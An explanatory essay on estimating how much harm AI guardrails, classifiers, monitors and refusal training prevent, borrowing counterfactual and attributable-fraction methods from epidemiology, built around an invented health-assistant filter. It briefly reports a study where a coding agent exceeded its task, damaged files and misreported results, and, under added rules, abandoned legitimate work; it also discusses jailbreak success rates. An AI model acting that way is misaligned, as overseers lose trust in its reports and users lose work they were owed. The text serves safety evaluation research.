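# Measuring how much harm an AI safety layer prevents

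## What it takes to say that a safety layer prevented harm

A safety layer, or guardrail, is a component that developers add to an AI system to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions, and could in principle switch off. One example is a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a nerve agent. A safety layer prevents harm only to the extent that more harm would have occurred without it. Any estimate of its benefit therefore compares what happened with the layer in place to what would have happened to the same users and requests without it (the unguarded counterfactual).

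Epidemiologists face the same problem with vaccines. A vaccinated person who stays healthy may never have been exposed to the virus, so the number of healthy vaccinated people does not show how many infections the vaccine prevented. To estimate that, researchers have to compare infection rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

How much harm a safety layer prevents can affect whether an AI developer releases a model at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google safety framework under which the company, before deploying a model with dangerous capabilities, considers how far its mitigations have reduced the risk. Judging that requires comparing the risk with and without the mitigations, and the figures that companies usually publish about their safety layers do not include this comparison.

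### Kinds of safety layer

Some layers come off a system easily and some hardly at all, which largely decides how well anyone can measure them.

Refusal training is the hardest safety layer to remove. The developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, so the safeguard is part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and can't be switched off. To see what would have happened without it, an evaluator needs another model, usually a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer all requests. That model may also differ from the original in ways unrelated to refusals.

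An input classifier reads the user's request before it reaches the model. An output classifier reads the model's answer before it reaches the user and, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains, can catch an innocent-looking request that produces a harmful answer. Both classifiers are separate from the model, so removing them leaves the model and everything around it unchanged. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses this property to test guardrails as plug-in modules on one fixed embodied agent, meaning an agent that acts through a real or simulated body. Every guardrail is tested under identical conditions, and the agent without a guardrail serves as a reference.

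Monitors watch a conversation, or the actions of an AI agent, and log, flag or interrupt what looks dangerous. An automatic interruption is as easy to disable as a filter, but the effect of a monitor that passes cases to human reviewers also depends on what those people decide, perhaps days later. A safety layer's effect also depends on the point at which it checks. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a guardrail for AI agents and tests it, in live use, on the agent's final reply. Many attacks in one of the test collections did their damage before that point, through side effects outside the conversation, and the evaluation kept only the 35 cases whose harm a check of the final reply could still stop. Such a check cannot prevent the harm in the discarded cases, however accurate it is.

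Account bans act on people, who can change their behavior in response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. Lifting that ban would not restore the earlier situation, because the operators now know that OpenAI caught them and may have moved to other tools.

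Product restrictions limit what a group of users can do. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that teenagers on ChatGPT will lose access to practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent. A restriction like this is often just a setting that is technically simple to lift for a random group of users, though it may be wrong to lift it for teenagers.

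Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for stacking safeguards so that if one fails, others may still hold. Harm measured "without the layer" is therefore nearly always harm measured with all the other layers still on.

### One conversation, two outcomes

Statisticians describe counterfactuals using potential outcomes. For a single conversation, let Y(1) be the outcome with the safety layer in place and Y(0) the outcome without it. Each outcome equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The harm that the layer prevents in that conversation is Y(0) − Y(1). Four combinations of the two outcomes are possible.

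| Without the layer, Y(0) | With the layer, Y(1) | Y(0) − Y(1) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No harm | 1 | The layer prevents harm |
| Harm | Harm | 0 | The layer makes no difference |
| No harm | No harm | 0 | The layer makes no difference |
| No harm | Harm | −1 | The layer causes harm |

Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If the layer was on and the user came to no harm, the conversation belongs in either the top row or the third, and we can't tell which from the log. Better record-keeping would not help, because nobody can observe the outcome that didn't happen.

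The bottom row is easy to forget. For example, a parent with a feverish child asks at night how much of a medicine is too much, a filter wrongly blocks the question as dangerous, and the parent guesses the dose.

No one can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for a single conversation, but we can often estimate their averages across a large group. To do this, we compare two groups of conversations that are alike in everything except the safety layer. The risk, meaning the share of conversations that end in harm, estimates the average of Y(1) in one group and the average of Y(0) in the other. These estimates can mislead if the groups differ in other ways that affect harm.

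The example used from here on is a health-information assistant with a filter against dangerous dosing advice. The assistant and the numbers below are invented. When people look up dosing information without an assistant, 20 in every 100,000 searches lead to a harmful outcome. With the assistant, the rate is 100 in every 100,000 conversations without the filter and 35 with it.

The filter lowers the risk by a net 65 harmful outcomes per 100,000. If it causes 10 by turning away people who needed the answer, it must prevent 75. The risks with and without the filter are consistent with anything from 65 prevented and none caused to 100 prevented and 35 caused. Compared with no assistant, the filtered assistant still adds 15 harmful outcomes per 100,000. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its filter prevents 65 harms even though its filtered product leaves people worse off than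 an ordinary search would.

### Counts of blocks and bans

Companies most often publish counts of their own actions. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Rijo points out, gave no baseline for comparison. A referral is a more serious step than an automatic block, but neither count measures prevented harm. To estimate how much harm the referrals prevented, one would need to know how many of the people referred would have hurt someone, and in how many of those cases the referral changed what happened.

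The number of blocks is even further removed from harm. Suppose that the health assistant's filter blocks 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations (also an invented number) and that the risk falls by 65 per 100,000. The number of blocks is then about fifteen times the net reduction in harm. Part of the difference comes from blocking nursing students, worried carers, novelists, and curious people who would never have acted on the answer. In other cases the model would have declined to answer even without the filter. Some blocked users will also rephrase the question, get their answer on the second try and come to harm anyway, so their blocks are counted although they prevented no harm.

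The count of blocked requests can also move in the wrong direction. It rises if the operator makes the filter more sensitive, even if all the additional blocks are of harmless questions, or if more people attack the system. It falls if determined users give up and go elsewhere, whether or not they find what they want there. An evaluator has to check what the blocked requests would have produced before using the count as evidence of prevented harm.

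Bans raise the same question on a larger scale. OpenAI judged that the Russian campaign appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. This estimate is more useful than the number of banned accounts because it concerns harm, but it covers only the period before the ban. The benefit of the ban is the harm the campaign would have gone on to do without it.

### What a classifier's score measures

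Researchers usually test safety classifiers on texts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 openly available classifiers on 79,331 samples, 43,393 of them labeled "unsafe". It ranked the classifiers by recall, the share of unsafe samples that a classifier flags. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest recall, at 83.97 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are unsafe, was 68.79 percent, and its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 75.63 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model five times as large, missed 75 percent of the unsafe samples.

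The comparison is useful to a developer who needs a filter for this kind of text, but it doesn't show that installing Qwen Guard prevents 84 percent of the harm an assistant would otherwise do.

Part of the reason is how Harsh and colleagues built the test. They counted Qwen Guard's third label, "controversial", as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the classifier's recall would have dropped to 46.75 percent and its rank from first to tenth. The safe samples all come from one dataset, in which a text counts as unsafe if an automatic toxicity score exceeds 0.5. The study's results for other cut-offs imply that about four in five of these "safe" texts score above 0.3, so most of them are borderline. This helps explain why Qwen Guard flagged about 46 percent of them. Ordinary traffic would probably produce a lower rate of false alarms.

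The share of unsafe texts also affects how many of a safety layer's flags are correct. In the benchmark, 55 percent of samples are unsafe. In ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts from a public chatbot that Artificial Analysis included in its own comparison, roughly 7 percent are toxic. At that share, with the same recall and false alarm rate, Qwen Guard's precision would be about 12 percent, so about seven in eight flags would fall on harmless prompts.

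Scores also depend on whether a classifier's training data included the test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The model with the best overall accuracy, a larger Qwen model, correctly classified 91.0 percent of the prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8 percent of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data.

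Even with a flawless test set, scoring only prompts would not show whether a safety layer prevented harm. Harsh and colleagues scored prompts and no responses, as did Artificial Analysis with its 7,232 prompts. Neither study could observe whether an assistant would have given a harmful answer to the prompts that a classifier allowed or to those it blocked. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), formally defines an attack as successful if and only if the guardrail allows it and the model produces harmful content. It therefore separates two measures. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the classifier allows, and the attack success rate is the share that the classifier allows and that also draw a harmful response.

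The share of dangerous requests that a filter catches can differ greatly from the share of harm it prevents. A filter that catches 84 percent of dangerous requests prevents no harm if the model behind it would have refused them all. Another filter may catch only 30 percent and still prevent most of the harm, if those are the requests that the model would have answered.

### A low harm rate with the layer on

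An operator might report on the whole system instead of the classifier, stating that harmful outcomes occur in 35 of every 100,000 conversations with the filter on. This figure does measure harm, but it is only the average of Y(1), and a low value has several possible explanations. One is that the users may be harmless. If the health assistant served only hospital pharmacists, its harm rate would be low with the filter and probably just as low without it.

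The model may also refuse on its own. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates refusals that come from a guardrail from refusals that come from the model behind it. On one model, judges counted 100 of 100 responses as refusals with a guardrail that handles both images and text, and 91 of 100 with a guardrail that reads only text. The image-capable guardrail had produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but the text-only guardrail had produced none of its 91, so the refusal rate alone would make it look effective when it had done nothing. The image-capable guardrail's 99 refusals don't amount to 99 prevented harms either, since the text-only result suggests that the model would have refused most of the requests by itself.

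Testing the model without a safeguard clears up much of this. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacked a model with no added safeguard and got harmful output in about 74 percent of attempts. With a guard model in front, the rate fell to 3 percent. With five of the six other safeguards, the rate stayed within the margin of error of the undefended result. The guard model's 3 percent is impressive because the undefended rate was so high. If the undefended rate had been only 4 percent, the same result would have meant that the guard model added almost nothing.

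### How little is known about real use

Comparisons of this kind remain rare outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research published before December 2025, lists "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses" as a key challenge for policymakers. It adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that better assessments would need more access to data on how people use deployed models.

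The same review describes content filters as a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict risk in the real world. The review contradicts itself less than it seems to, because a filter can be very effective in tests while its real-world effect remains unmeasured. Part of the reason, according to their 2025 update, is that companies develop and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data. The newer benchmarks from 2026 have improved on the tests, but they still score prompts and responses, and a harmful response does not necessarily injure anyone.

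### The order of the evaluator's decisions

An evaluator who wants to do better has five decisions to make, and the order matters because each one narrows the next.

The first step is to specify which quantity is being claimed. "The filter prevents 65 harms per 100,000 conversations" and "the filter removes 65 percent of the harm" are different claims, although the example's round numbers make them look alike. Both also differ from the share of harm removed when the filter covers only some of the traffic.

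The right comparison depends on the question. The filter's own effect should be measured against the unguarded assistant, where the rate is 100 per 100,000. Whether the product should exist is a question for comparison with no assistant at all, where the rate is 20 per 100,000. Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, adds the possibility that a rival's equally capable model with weaker protections is already public, in which case a user whom one company turns away can use that model instead.

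The evaluator then chooses which outcome to measure. Most studies count dangerous answers, such as bad dosing advice, because they are easier to count than actual harms, such as overdoses. Dangerous answers are then a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for the harm itself, and someone has to show that harm rises and falls with their number.

It makes sense to pick a design only after answering the earlier questions. Options include running the same prompts with and without the filter, running a trial with human participants, withholding the filter from a random part of live traffic, and comparing records from before and after its launch. Evaluators tend to start with the design and whatever data they have, so the available data determine their answers to the earlier questions by default.

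The last step is extrapolation, which means deciding how far a result from these users, this model and these attacks applies to others. If the health assistant's filter removed 65 percent of the harm among adults asking in English, its effect among teenagers trying to get around it is still unknown.

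## The fractions that express prevented harm

A company can express the harm its safety layer prevents as a number or as a share, and a share can have more than one denominator. The invented health assistant's filter prevents 65 harmful outcomes per 100,000 conversations, or about one per 1,540. It prevents 65 percent of the harm the assistant would cause without it, and 81 percent of the harm the assistant would add beyond that of ordinary searching. All four figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions, and a company that chooses among them after seeing the results will be tempted to publish the largest.

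The calculations use the three risks from the example. R₀ is the risk with the unguarded assistant (100 per 100,000), R₁ is the risk with the guarded one (35), and B is the risk when people search without an assistant (20).

### Numbers of harms

Subtracting the guarded risk from the unguarded risk gives the absolute reduction:

R₀ − R₁ = 100 − 35 = 65 per 100,000 conversations

An operator with two million conversations a month can multiply the absolute reduction by that number and expect about 1,300 fewer harmful outcomes a month. The absolute reduction is useful for deciding whether to run the filter at all, because the filter's drawbacks, such as computing time and wrongly blocked questions, also grow with the number of conversations.

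The filter has to guard about 1,540 conversations (100,000 divided by 65) to prevent one harm. Clinical researchers call the equivalent figure the "number needed to treat", and *Calculating confidence intervals for impact numbers* describes its counterparts for exposures in epidemiology. If the filter cost a tenth of a cent per conversation, each prevented harm would cost about $1.54.

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) provides real figures for the same calculation. The coding agent Claude Code attempted each of 100 programming tasks three times without a safety layer and three times with one, a set of 15 written rules that the researchers had derived from earlier failures. Reviewers called a run abnormal if, for example, the agent went beyond its task, damaged the project's files or reported results that the evidence did not support. They found 207 abnormal runs out of 300 without the rules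 (69.0 percent) and 80 out of 300 with them (26.7 percent). The absolute reduction is 42.3 percentage points, so the rules prevented one abnormal run for every 2.4 runs they covered. The average cost of a run rose from 15.8 to 16.2 cents, which comes to about one cent per abnormal run prevented.

The larger drawback was lost work. With the rules, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate parts of the task in 58 of 300 runs, compared with none without them. That is nearly one such failure for every two abnormal runs the rules prevented.

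The figure of 2.4 runs depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because each task contained a step meant to provoke abnormal behavior. If only 6.9 percent of unguarded runs were abnormal in ordinary work and the rules prevented the same share of them, the rules would have to be applied to about 24 runs, instead of 2.4, to prevent one abnormal run. Absolute figures from a stress test therefore can't be used without adjustment in a budget for everyday use.

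### Shares of harm

The preventable fraction is the share of unguarded harm that the layer removes where it is active:

1 − R₁/R₀ = 1 − 35/100 = 65 percent

The relative risk reduction, as clinical researchers call it, is 61 percent for Dai and Wang's rules. Vaccine researchers call the same quantity vaccine efficacy. It is the natural figure for choosing between two filters tested on the same cases. It also often carries over better than the absolute reduction to settings where harm is rarer or more common, though this isn't guaranteed.

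A share does not show how much harm there was to begin with. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that a small attributable share where a disease is common may reflect more disease than a large share where it is rare. Likewise, a filter that removes only 20 percent of a risk of 1,000 per 100,000 prevents 200 harms, about three times as many as the health assistant's filter.

A fourth measure counts only the harm that the assistant adds to what people would have suffered anyway:

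(R₀ − R₁)/(R₀ − B) = (100 − 35)/(100 − 20) = 65/80 = 81 percent

A developer can use this figure to see how much of the problem it introduced has been fixed by the filter. A decision about release also requires knowing the remaining 15 harms per 100,000, because removing 81 percent of a very large added risk could still leave an unacceptable product.

The 81 percent is also less stable than the 65 percent, because it depends on a third risk that the developer may know only roughly. If searching without an assistant led to 50 harms per 100,000 instead of 20, the same filter would remove 130 percent of the added harm, because the guarded assistant would be safer than searching. At 95 per 100,000, the result would be 1,300 percent. If searching were more dangerous than the unguarded assistant, there would be no added harm to remove and the fraction would be meaningless. Anyone who publishes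 this measure should publish all three risks with it.

### When the layer covers only part of the traffic

So far the filter has been on or off for everyone. In practice, a company may run a filter in its own app but not for outside developers who build on the same model. Suppose the health assistant's filter covers 60 percent of conversations, and users with and without the filter are otherwise alike. The harmful outcomes in 100,000 conversations are then as follows.

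| Conversations | No filter anywhere | Filter on 60 percent | Filter everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 now guarded | 60 | 21 | 21 |
| 40,000 now unguarded | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| All 100,000 | 100 | 61 | 35 |

The prevented fraction is the proportion by which harm is lower now than it would be with no filter anywhere. It is (100 − 61)/100, or 39 percent, which equals the coverage multiplied by the preventable fraction (0.60 × 0.65). It measures what the filter has achieved so far, so it is useful for deciding whether to keep the filter.

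The attributable fraction for being unguarded compares the present situation with one where the filter covers all traffic. It is (61 − 35)/61, or 43 percent, and is useful for deciding whether to extend the filter to the remaining traffic. The 39 and 43 percent can't be added, because the first is a share of 100 harms and the second a share of 61.

Low coverage can make an effective measure look weak. *Counterfactual-Based Prevented and Preventable Proportions* (Yamada and Kuroki, 2017) repeats a textbook example in which 40 percent of a population has had a vaccine. The disease affects 10 percent of unvaccinated people and 2 percent of vaccinated people, so the vaccine cuts a recipient's risk by 80 percent. Yet the program has prevented only 32 percent of potential cases, while vaccinating everyone would prevent 71 percent of those that still occur. Someone who saw only the 32 percent figure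 might end the program when it would be better to expand it.

High coverage creates the opposite illusion, that an effective layer doesn't work. Yamada and Kuroki recount that during a 1970 measles epidemic in Texarkana, Texas, the public began to doubt the vaccine after some vaccinated children fell ill, although its efficacy was 95.9 percent. If the health assistant's filter covered 95 percent of conversations, about 87 percent of the harmful outcomes would occur in guarded conversations, because so few conversations would be unguarded. Incidents that occurred with the filter on are therefore poor evidence that it doesn't work.

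Epidemiologists use "preventable fraction" for both the 65 percent and the 43 percent, so checking the denominator is safer than trusting the label. For the health assistant, the term always means the 65 percent.

### Levin's formula and Miettinen's

These fractions come from early research on smoking. In the early 1950s the epidemiologist Richard Doll compared 11,189 lung cancer deaths with the 1,875 he would have expected if nobody smoked. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) gives the resulting share of deaths attributable to smoking as 83 percent.

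Morton Levin published a general formula in 1953. His idea, as *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* explains it, was to divide the cases among exposed people into those one would expect anyway, judging by the unexposed, and the excess. The formula needs only the share of the population that is exposed, p, and the relative risk, RR, which is the risk of exposed people divided by that of unexposed people:

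Attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

For the health assistant, the harmful exposure is the lack of a filter, so the share p is 0.40. RR is the unguarded risk divided by the guarded risk, 100/35, or 2.86. The formula gives 0.743/1.743, or 43 percent, which matches the table.

Olli Miettinen's *Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure* (1974) calculates the fraction from the cases, multiplying the share of them that were exposed by (RR − 1)/RR. In the example, 40 of the 61 harmful outcomes, or 66 percent, occur in unguarded conversations, and (RR − 1)/RR is 65 percent, so the product is again 43 percent. An operator can use this version without knowing the total traffic, given a representative set of harm reports, a record of whether the filter was on in each case, and a risk ratio from a trial.

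The choice of formula matters when guarded and unguarded users differ in other ways that affect harm, which is called confounding. *Attributable fraction and related measures* (Suzuki and Yamamoto, 2023) gives an invented example about excess weight and death. Overweight people have 1.2 times the risk of people of normal weight, both among smokers and among nonsmokers. But most of the smokers are of normal weight, so overweight people seem to have only 0.8 times the risk in the raw data.

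The true attributable fraction is 7.4 percent. Levin's formula gives minus 11 percent with the raw ratio and 9.1 percent with the corrected one, so it is wrong even when the ratio is properly corrected. Miettinen's formula gives the correct 7.4 percent with the corrected ratio. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* notes that researchers often use Levin's formula anyway, because published figures on exposure are easier to find for a whole population than for cases. An AI company that keeps its own logs has less need to use Levin's formula.

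Miettinen's paper also defined the prevented fraction, for which he knew of no earlier formula. He warned that it is not simply an attributable fraction with a minus sign. For the health assistant, if the filter is treated as the exposure, with p at 0.60 and a risk ratio of 0.35, Levin's formula gives minus 64 percent. Dropping the minus sign would imply that the filter had prevented 64 percent of the harm, when it had prevented 39 percent.

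Levin's formula uses the wrong denominator for measuring prevention. It divides by the cases that occurred, 61 in the example, instead of the cases that would have occurred without the filter. Miettinen reconstructed that second number using the risk ratio. With a risk ratio of 0.35, the 21 harmful outcomes in guarded conversations would have been 21/0.35, or 60, without the filter. Adding the 40 from unguarded conversations gives 100 potential harms, of which the filter prevented 39.

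### Which people the layer saved

All of these measures are net figures, which compare totals and do not identify the people who escaped harm. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) showed that this is a limit of the data and that a larger study would not remove it.

Greenland and Robins give the example of a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, while 18 would have done so without the radiation. In their terms, the six additional cases are excess cases, and the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent.

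Two possible explanations fit the count of 24 leukemia cases against an expected 18. The radiation may have given six men leukemia and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every leukemia forward by five years, so that six cases that would have appeared after the study ended appeared during it. In that case, the radiation harmed all 24 men. The etiologic fraction, the share of cases in which the exposure played any causal role, would be 25 percent under the first explanation and 100 percent under the second. Only biological knowledge could show which is correct.

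Greenland and Robins note that the same distinction applies to prevention, where delaying a disease is the counterpart of bringing it forward. The health assistant's filter may stop someone tonight who finds the same bad dosing advice elsewhere next week. The filter prevented that harm when measured over one day, but only postponed it when measured over a month. In their extreme example, rabies killed every American born in 1860 who developed symptoms, but all of them would have died within 120 years anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero. A figure for prevented harm therefore needs a stated time period.

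Whether a delay counts as a benefit depends on the decision. Greenland and Robins consider the excess fraction suitable when all that matters is whether harm occurs by a certain time, as with deaths during childbirth. When timing also matters, they recommend measuring the time gained or lost directly. A filter that delays a computer attack by a month may be very valuable if the software's maintainers fix the flaw within that month. A count of attacks over a year would not show this benefit.

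Apart from delaying harm, a layer that reduces harm overall can also save some people and hurt others. Yamada and Kuroki name the four possible pairs of outcomes: "doomed" (harm with or without protection), "preventive" (harm only without it), "causative" (harm only with it) and "immune" (no harm either way). The table shows the two extremes that fit the health assistant's risks.

| Type, per 100,000 conversations | The filter never causes harm | The filter causes as much harm as the data allow |
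|---|---|---|
| Doomed | 35 | 0 |
| Preventive | 65 | 100 |
| Causative | 0 | 35 |
| Immune | 99,900 | 99,865 |
| Harm without the filter | 100 | 100 |
| Harm with the filter | 35 | 35 |

The filter averts between 65 and 100 percent of the unguarded cases. The figure is exactly 65 percent only if the filter never harms anyone, an assumption that Yamada and Kuroki call negative monotonicity. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "harm rate" for the share of individuals who do worse under an action that is better on average. For this filter, the harm rate is between 0 and 35 per 100,000.

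The operator can often decide whether to keep the filter despite this uncertainty, since the total number of people harmed falls by 65 either way. The uncertainty matters more when someone wants to improve the filter, because 35 people harmed by wrongful blocks would call for a different fix than 35 harmed by answers the filter failed to block.

It can also matter in court. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposed American law that would have compensated people with cancer only if radiation had more likely than not caused their disease. Suppose a court applied the same test to someone injured after using the unguarded assistant, asking whether the filter would more likely than not have prevented the injury. With nothing else known about the person, the probability is at least 65 percent, so the claim would succeed. If the preventable fraction were 40 percent, the probability could be anything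 from 40 to 100 percent, and the court could not decide the case from the net figure.

Dai and Wang's results suggest roughly where one real layer falls in such a range. Of their 100 tasks, 41 showed abnormal behavior only without the rules, 33 both with and without them, 3 only with them, and 23 in neither condition. The rules therefore eliminated abnormal behavior in 41 of the 74 tasks that showed it without them, or 55 percent. Subtracting the 3 tasks that showed it only with the rules gives a net reduction of 38 tasks, or 51 percent.

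The small gap suggests that the rules rarely caused abnormal behavior themselves. But a coding agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so chance alone could put a task among the 41 or the 3. The reviewers also judged the guarded runs one by one and concluded that the rules had prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced one in 7. The net figure of 122 is close to the drop of 127 in abnormal runs, although the reviewers could tell which runs had the rules.

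The gap would probably be wider for a filter on health questions, because a health assistant's wrongful refusal can itself lead to an overdose, as with the parent who has to guess the dose. When a coding agent refuses legitimate work, the user loses time, which Dai and Wang count separately from abnormal behavior.

### How the mix of cases sets the result

Greenland and Robins also warn against treating a fraction as a constant. The gene for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, causes severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats very little of it, the share of disability attributable to the gene approaches zero. A filter's preventable fraction is likewise specific to a group of users and a model.

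Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, work out exactly how the mix of people enters the result. They divide a population into strata, meaning groups in which a treatment may work differently well, and prove that the overall fraction is a weighted average of the fractions in the strata:

Overall fraction = sum over all strata of (fraction in the stratum × the stratum's share of cases)

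The weights are shares of the cases, not of the people. In their invented trial of a preventive treatment, half of the participants belong to a high-risk stratum, which produces 66 percent of the cases. Another 20 percent belong to a low-risk stratum, which produces 9 percent. Treating everyone would prevent 25 percent of the cases in the high-risk stratum and 14 percent in the low-risk one, and the overall figure of 23 percent lies close to the result for the high-risk participants. (Gonçalves and Suzuki calculate the share of current cases that full coverage would prevent, the quantity that is 43 percent for the health assistant. If nobody has the treatment yet, it equals the preventable fraction.)

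By this formula, the same filter can prevent very different shares of harm, depending on who causes it. Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of the harm from casual misuse, such as a careless question typed once, but only 20 percent of the harm from determined users who rephrase until they succeed. If each group causes half of the harm that would occur without the filter, the overall preventable fraction is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20, or 55 percent. If determined users cause 90 percent of that harm, the fraction is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20, or 27 percent.

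In a benchmark, the person who selects the prompts sets these weights, often without noticing. Suppose an unguarded model gives a harmful answer to 10 percent of casual prompts and 90 percent of determined ones. One team tests the filter on 900 casual and 100 determined prompts. Without the filter, each group yields 90 harmful answers, so the two groups count equally and the team reports a preventable fraction of 55 percent. Another team uses 500 prompts of each kind, gets 50 harmful answers from the casual prompts and 450 from the determined ones, and reports 27 percent. A team that used only casual prompts would report 90 percent. The filter, the model and the users' behavior are the same in all three tests.

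Gonçalves and Suzuki recommend publishing the fraction for each stratum along with the information needed to calculate its weight. For a safety layer, that means listing the number of harmful answers with and without the layer for each type of prompt. A reader who believes that determined users cause 70 percent of the real harm can then recalculate the result as 41 percent. Dai and Wang's 61 percent would be easier to apply elsewhere with such a breakdown, because they inserted several kinds of steps to provoke the agent, including unsafe requests, missing files and ambiguous instructions.

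The weights must be each group's share of the harm that occurs without the filter. Incident reports collected with the filter on give the wrong weights. In the even split, each group accounts for 50 harms without the filter. With it on, 5 casual and 40 determined cases remain, so determined users account for 89 percent of the reports. Using those shares as weights would give a preventable fraction of 28 percent, although the filter removed 55 percent of the harm. This is another form of Miettinen's denominator problem, since the reports leave out the cases the filter prevented.

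### A fraction needs an intervention

In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2006), Beverly Levine argues that a statement such as "this share of deaths is attributable to obesity" has little practical meaning until someone names an intervention that would bring obese people's risk down to that of others while changing nothing else. This objection applies even if every number in the formula is right. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect mortality differently from widespread liposuction, and neither effect would necessarily match the fraction, which comes from comparing people who already differ in weight.

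Unlike obesity, a safety layer is itself an intervention that someone can switch on and off. If a trial compares the assistant with and without a particular filter, the 65 percent describes the filter's effect on the trial's users, which answers Levine's question. Her objection is stronger against claims about exposures that nobody has manipulated. One such claim is that 80 percent of the harm with the unguarded health assistant is attributable to the assistant, since the risk falls from 100 to 20 without it. This is true only if people who lose the assistant turn to an ordinary search. If they turn to another unguarded chatbot, removing the assistant may not prevent any harm.

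Levine also points out that a broad definition of the exposure inflates the attributable fraction. If being older than 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, the fraction is 100 percent, which doesn't help explain what causes the disease. "Unguarded" can also be defined broadly. Suppose that, of the 60,000 guarded conversations in the example, 20,000 run on an outdated version of the filter with a risk of 55 per 100,000, and 40,000 run on the current version with a risk of 25 per 100,000, so that the average is still 35. A critic who counts the outdated version as unguarded, and compares everything with the current one, can attribute (61 − 25)/61, or 59 percent, of the harm to inadequate protection instead of 43 percent. Both figures can be defended, but the 43 percent corresponds to extending the filter as it stands, and the 59 percent to extending the current version and also replacing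 the outdated one.

When full coverage is unrealistic, Mansournia and Altman recommend the generalized impact fraction, which measures the effect of a partial change. For example, raising the filter's coverage from 60 to 80 percent would lower the risk from 61 to 48 per 100,000, preventing 21 percent of current harm.

They add that the usual calculation assumes that removing one risk leaves all others unchanged, which may be false. People who give up smoking may also drink less. Users who encounter a new filter may switch to a product without one. Suppose the company extends its filter to the remaining 40,000 conversations and a quarter of them move to a rival assistant with a risk of 100 per 100,000. Those 10,000 conversations lead to 10 harms, and the 30,000 that stay lead to 10.5. Total harm then falls from 61 to 41.5 instead of 35, a reduction of 32 percent rather than the 43 percent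 calculated from the attributable fraction.

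## Choosing the unguarded comparison

All the calculations for the invented health assistant so far have assumed a known unguarded risk of 100 harmful outcomes per 100,000 conversations. In practice, an evaluator has to set up an unguarded condition before measuring its risk. The evaluator could switch the filter off, loosen it, replace it with a competitor's filter, or look up how an older version of the assistant performed. These options produce different numbers with different meanings.

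Medical researchers make the same choice when they decide what the control group in a drug trial will receive. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) wrote a standard guide, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. According to ICH, the one major purpose of a control group is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from those with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the patient's expectations.

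Researchers usually need a concurrent control group, drawn from the same population as the treated group and followed over the same period. They can do without one only if they can reliably predict how untreated patients would fare. This is rarely possible in medicine and probably harder for AI systems, whose models, users and attackers can all change within a few months.

### Five kinds of control

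ICH distinguishes five kinds of control group, and each has a counterpart for safety layers.

| Control in a drug trial | Counterpart for a safety layer | Can it show that the layer works? | Can it show how much harm the layer prevents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The layer runs but does not act | Yes | Yes |
| No treatment | No layer | Yes, but less reliably if people know which arm they are in | Yes, with the same weakness |
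| Different dose | A different threshold | Yes, if stricter settings lead to less harm | Only if one arm has the layer off |
| Active treatment | A rival layer | Yes, if the new layer does better; sometimes, if it does equally well | No |
| External control | An earlier version or another product | Only if the effect is very large | Only roughly |

The closest equivalent to a placebo is a filter in shadow mode, which checks every conversation and logs what it would have blocked, but lets everything through. Users in both arms then wait equally long for their answers, so the arms differ only in whether the filter blocks anything.

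Sometimes the inactive part of a treatment has effects too. For example, the cream that carries a skin drug may irritate the skin. A trial that gives the plain cream to the control group would miss this, because both groups would be affected equally. ICH's solution is to add an arm with no treatment. A filter can have the same problem if it delays every answer by several seconds, because some users will give up and guess even when nothing is blocked. A comparison with shadow mode would leave out the harm from this delay, so measuring it requires an arm without the filter.

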